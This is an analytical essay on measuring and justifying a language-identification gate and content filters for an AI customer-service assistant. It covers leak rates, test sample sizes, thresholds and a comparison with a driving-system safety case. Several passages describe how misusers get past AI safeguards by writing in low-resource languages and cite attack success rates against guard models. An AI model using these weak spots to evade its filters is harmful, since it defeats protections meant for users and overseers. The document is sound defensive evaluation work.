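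Older results show a steeper decline for languages with little digital text. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested a filter called Aegis-Defensive on a collection of user prompts. Its F1 score fell from 64 in English to 54 in Chinese, German and Russian, and to 23 in Bengali and Swahili. On another dataset, it fell only from 85 to 67. The filter also raised more false alarms in the low-resource languages, so it might wrongly block a harmless leaked message.

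Moderation systems can miss harmful texts or flag harmless ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five systems on hate speech in 11 languages, although three were designed for a different task. None of the five had low rates of both errors in any language. One system, which relied on a list of words, tended to miss many harmful texts in languages where it wrongly flagged few harmless ones, and to miss fewer where it wrongly flagged more.

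Attacks on at least one family of models succeeded most often in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that attacks on 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models succeeded 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Excluding cases where the models failed to understand the request changed these rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. A company using one of these models would gain little protection by blocking Bengali inputs, but if it accepted them, it would still have to test its own content filter in Bengali.

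Model size seems to matter too. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found that translating users' requests barely affected the strongest guard models but did affect small ones. The company therefore can't base its safety case on a general figure from the literature for how much worse safeguards perform in other languages. It needs a miss rate for its own safeguards in each language, or it has to assume that they miss everything.

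### When the gate and the filter fail together

Multiplying 41 percent by 30 percent assumes that, within the weakest group, the gate and the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the safeguards are just as likely to miss a request the gate admits as one it rejects. This assumption may be wrong.

Of 1,000 harmful requests in this group, the gate admits 410, and the safeguards would miss 300 if they received all 1,000. The number that get past both depends on how many of those 300 are among the 410 admitted.

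| Overlap | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| The safeguards catch every request that the gate admits | 0 |
| The two fail independently | 123 |
| The gate admits every request that the safeguards would miss | 300 |

The same two error rates are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 30 percent. In the worst case, the gate rejects 59 percent of the requests but has no effect on harm, because the safeguards would have stopped all of those requests anyway.

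The overlap could be smaller or larger than independence predicts. The gate is more likely to admit a message that contains many English words, and an English filter probably works better on such a message, which would reduce the overlap. Very short messages may contain too little text for either program to work well, which would increase it.

To find out, the company would have to run harmful test requests in each language through the gate and safeguards together and count how many get past both. If about 12 percent of 1,000 requests got past, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Studies usually measure only one of the two parts. Shan and colleagues tested only filters, and *CommonLID* tested only identifiers. Kabir and colleagues came closer by testing Bangla prompts on a content filter combined with a language model, but they had no language gate.

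Clymer and colleagues avoid most of the problem by having the red team attack nearly all the safeguards at once. They test account bans separately, mainly because constant bans would interrupt the red team's work, and add the estimated delay to the results. A company could also measure the language gate separately if that is more convenient, but it would then have to justify how it combines the results.

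### How published averages hide a leak

A company that doesn't run its own tests might look for a leak rate in a published benchmark. The closest standard measure is the false positive rate, but researchers usually average it over all labels, so a serious leak can have almost no effect on the published figure.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 texts in each of 100 languages. An identifier labels every text correctly except those in one language, all of which it labels as English.

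| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Leak rate for that language at an English-only gate | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% |
| False positive rate for English | 1,000 / 99,000 = about 1% |
| False positive rate averaged over all 100 labels | about 0.01% |

The average is low because the other 99 labels have a false positive rate of zero. A reader who mistook 0.01 percent for the leak rate would expect one message in 10,000 to leak, even from a language in which every message leaks.

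*CommonLID* reports averages of this kind for GlotLID on its combined test data: 0.006 percent over 1,351 languages and 0.1 percent over 76. The result for 1,351 languages looks about 17 times better, but most of this difference comes from the number of labels. If every language has equally many texts and every wrong answer is another language on the list, the averaged false positive rate is the share of wrong answers divided by the number of languages minus one. Multiplying back gives these shares:

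- 0.006% × 1,350 = 8.1% for the 1,351 languages
- 0.1% × 75 = 7.5% for the 76 languages

These are rough estimates because the number of texts in the test data varies by language. They suggest that GlotLID made mistakes about equally often in both comparisons. Neither average shows how many texts GlotLID mislabelled as English. For an English-only gate, the company needs a simpler table that lists how many texts were tested in each language and how many the gate admitted.

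### How many texts a test needs

A gate that admits none of the test texts in a language may still have a leak rate above zero. If the true leak rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen texts produce no leaks is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n.

| Texts tested without a leak | Upper limit for the leak rate at 95% confidence |
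|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,012 | 0.3% |

About 300 texts without a leak support a claim that the leak rate is below 1 percent. If one text leaks, the company needs 473 texts to support the same claim, and if two leak, it needs 628. A company whose English safeguards miss 5 percent only has to show that the leak rate is below 5 percent, and 59 texts without a leak are enough for that.

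Common benchmarks vary widely in size. *CommonLID* uses 300 lines per language from three of its test collections, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights provides only about 90. In the paper's new web benchmark, four of the 109 language varieties have a single line each. A correct answer on that line would support only the claim that the leak rate is below 95 percent.

Testing many languages also makes it likely that some will show no leaks by chance. If 100 languages all had a true leak rate of exactly 1 percent, about five would produce no leaks in 300 texts each. To be 95 percent confident that all 100 are below 1 percent, the company would need about 757 texts without a leak in each language.

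These calculations also require the texts to be a random sample of the messages that the claim covers. If none of 300 Bible verses leaks, that supports a claim about Bible verses but is much weaker evidence about chat messages. Random samples of real messages can be hard to obtain. If one message in 100,000 is in a particular language, the company would expect to search 30 million messages to find 300, so it would usually have to pay speakers to write some instead.

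Even a perfect random sample of ordinary messages supports only a claim about ordinary messages. People trying to get past the gate choose their wording, so their leak rate may be higher than the test suggests. To make a claim about determined misusers, the company needs both the sample, which can reveal languages that routinely get past the gate, and a red team whose members write those languages well.

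### Moving the threshold

The company can reduce leaks by raising the identifier's threshold, provided that the gate refuses undecided input. The next table extends the invented example to three thresholds, with the gate described so far in the middle row. The leak rate for the larger group of languages is 2 percent at the low threshold, 1 percent at the middle one and 0.2 percent at the high one.

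| Threshold | English messages refused | Leaks | Pooled leak rate | Leak rate, weakest group | Harmful requests in the weakest group that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,910 | 2,640 | 8.8% | 70% | 21% |
| Middle | 9,700 | 1,500 | 5% | 41% | 12.3% |
| High | 38,800 | 504 | 1.7% | 15% | 4.5% |

Moving from the middle to the high setting means refusing another 29,100 English messages. If harmful requests are spread evenly, this reduces the missed cases due to leaks from 0.45 to 0.15, which would hardly justify the extra refusals. The change matters much more for determined misuse, because the weakest group's success rate falls below the 5 percent rate for English. Switching to another language then no longer makes misuse easier.

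This last result depends on the company knowing that its safeguards catch 70 percent of harmful requests in the weakest group. Without that evidence, the limit for the leak rate is 5 percent, and even the high setting exceeds it. Testing the safeguards in a few troublesome languages could therefore help the company more than raising the threshold further.

The company should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure the error rates on another. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same texts and reports the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. The sample-size calculations assume that the company fixed the threshold before the test.

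### When a result stops being valid

The pooled leak rate can rise when the mix of users changes, even if the gate stays the same. Suppose the assistant becomes popular in a new region and receives another 17,000 messages in the weakest group of languages, bringing that group's total to 20,000 messages and 8,200 leaks. With the 270 leaks from the other languages, there are now 8,470 leaks out of 47,000 messages, and the pooled rate has risen from 5 percent to 18 percent. The rates for the individual languages haven't changed, so a safety case that reports them separately would need new totals but not new tests.

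If the new users also write differently, for example in two-word replies instead of complete sentences, the company has to repeat the tests for the individual languages too.

The identifier needs a complete re-test after any change to its version, its threshold or the way text is cleaned beforehand, however small the change appears, because its errors may fall on different languages. *CommonLID* lowercased its test texts and removed digits and punctuation, which made the identifiers more robust. A gate that skips this step uses the identifier under different conditions from those of the test.

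Regular checks of admitted messages can reveal some changes early. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 admitted messages would contain about 16 leaks, about 13 from the weakest group. Reviewers would quickly notice that concentration, but they would be less likely to notice a language that ordinary users never write and a misuser might choose.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes this kind of follow-up. The red team continues its work after release, and the developer promises to fix a problem within one month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was soon enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the limit, because the misuse they considered requires weeks or months of work. A company worried about harm from a single answer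 could not wait a month for a fix.

### A braking system with an input detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a system that checks whether its input resembles its training data. The system, SMIRK, is experimental and brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The paper limits its safety claim to a narrow set of conditions, including country roads, clear daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. These conditions correspond to the assistant's declared scope.

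SMIRK's input detector compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. It does this well for images that resemble the training data and badly for unfamiliar ones. If the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold, SMIRK rejects the image and does not brake for it. This is meant to stop the car from braking suddenly for something that is not a pedestrian.

The safety case allows false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1 percent of images. Adding the detector reduced SMIRK's rate from 0.21 to 0.015 percent, which brought it under this limit. It also raised the share of pedestrians that SMIRK missed within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, still below the limit of 7 percent.

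Almost all of the additional misses involved the construction worker, one of three figures in the independent test, along with a woman in business clothes and a child. Over all distances, the detector caused SMIRK to miss the pedestrian in another 2,762 images, and he appeared in 2,546 of them. His miss rate rose from 0.08 to 3.8 percent, while the woman's rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent. The training data included no construction workers, which may explain the difference. The overall limits did not prevent this because they apply to all pedestrians together.

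The language gate could have a similar difference between groups, even though its overall false rejection rate is 1 percent. If 97,000 of the English messages had a rate of 5.5 percent and the other 873,000 had a rate of 0.5 percent, the gate would still reject 9,700 in total. Some dialect speakers could easily be in the group with the higher rate, as they were in the tests on tweets. This kind of error is dangerous for SMIRK because the car may hit someone, while a customer whom the language gate rejects usually loses only time. Both safety cases need a separate limit for each group, but the language gate needs these limits most urgently for leaks.

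The SMIRK test also shows how easily a detector can look better than it is. The detector rejected every unfamiliar object in the independent test, but these were only spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that such counterexamples have limited value, particularly when the data is simulated. Testing a language gate only against Japanese, Arabic and Russian would have the same weakness, because their different scripts make them easy to reject. The safety standard that Borg and colleagues followed also excludes deliberate attacks, so their results support a claim about ordinary driving but not about people who try to deceive the system.

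### Whether to use a gate at all

The company could improve its safeguards in other languages instead of keeping those languages out. Suppose it can get a multilingual filter that reduces the share of harmful requests missed to 8 percent in every other language and leaves it at 5 percent in English. The table compares three options for the same million invented messages.

| | Present safeguards, no gate | Present safeguards with a gate | Multilingual filter, no gate |
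|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases if harmful requests are spread evenly | 57.5 | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| Harmful requests in the weakest group that get through | 30% | 12.3% | 8% |
| English messages refused by mistake because of language | 0 | 9,700 | 0 |
| Messages in other languages refused because of language | 0 | 28,500 | 0 |

The multilingual filter does slightly worse than the gate on average but clearly better against determined misuse, and it doesn't turn anyone away because of language. It most helps honest customers who write in other languages and would otherwise get no answer.

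SEALGuard suggests that such filters are possible. Shan and colleagues took a language model already trained on Southeast Asian languages and trained it further on about 14,800 labelled prompts in English and nine other languages, using two consumer graphics cards. The resulting filter caught 97 percent of unsafe test prompts, compared with 49 percent for the larger Llama Guard 3. Its precision was 98.9 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.6 percent of the safe prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 6,200 of every million harmless messages. A multilingual filter would therefore also inconvenience some honest users, though the company's present filter presumably makes some of these mistakes too.

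The 97 percent result is probably optimistic. The same translation service produced the training and test prompts, so the test doesn't show how the filter handles text that people write themselves. The safe prompts also came from a different collection than the unsafe ones, so the filter may have learned to tell the collections apart as well as detect harm. Most importantly, the test covers only ten languages, so a company that relied on this filter would have no more evidence about the thousands of others than it has now.

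The best argument for a gate is that it limits exposure to languages in which the company can't test the safeguards. Testing the gate requires only ordinary text, so nobody has to write harmful requests or judge the answers. If the leak rate for a language is below 5 percent, fewer than 5 percent of a misuser's requests in that language can succeed, even if the safeguards fail every time. The multilingual filter offers no such limit for a language in which nobody has tested it.

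But the gate can support this claim only in languages for which the company has measured the leak rate. Once the company has found speakers of a language to write 300 ordinary messages, it could also pay them to translate harmful test requests, then use the translations to test the safeguards directly. If the safeguards do well, the company can add the language to its declared scope and serve customers who use it, whereas measuring the leak rate alone would only justify continuing to turn them away.

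Average harm is a weak reason for the customer-service assistant to use a gate. The company would refuse 38,200 messages to prevent about nine missed cases, most of which would probably be minor in customer service. A gate is easier to justify if a single missed request could cause serious harm, if few legitimate users write in other languages, or if the company can't yet test its safeguards in those languages. It could then be a sensible temporary measure, which the company relaxes one language at a time as it completes the tests.
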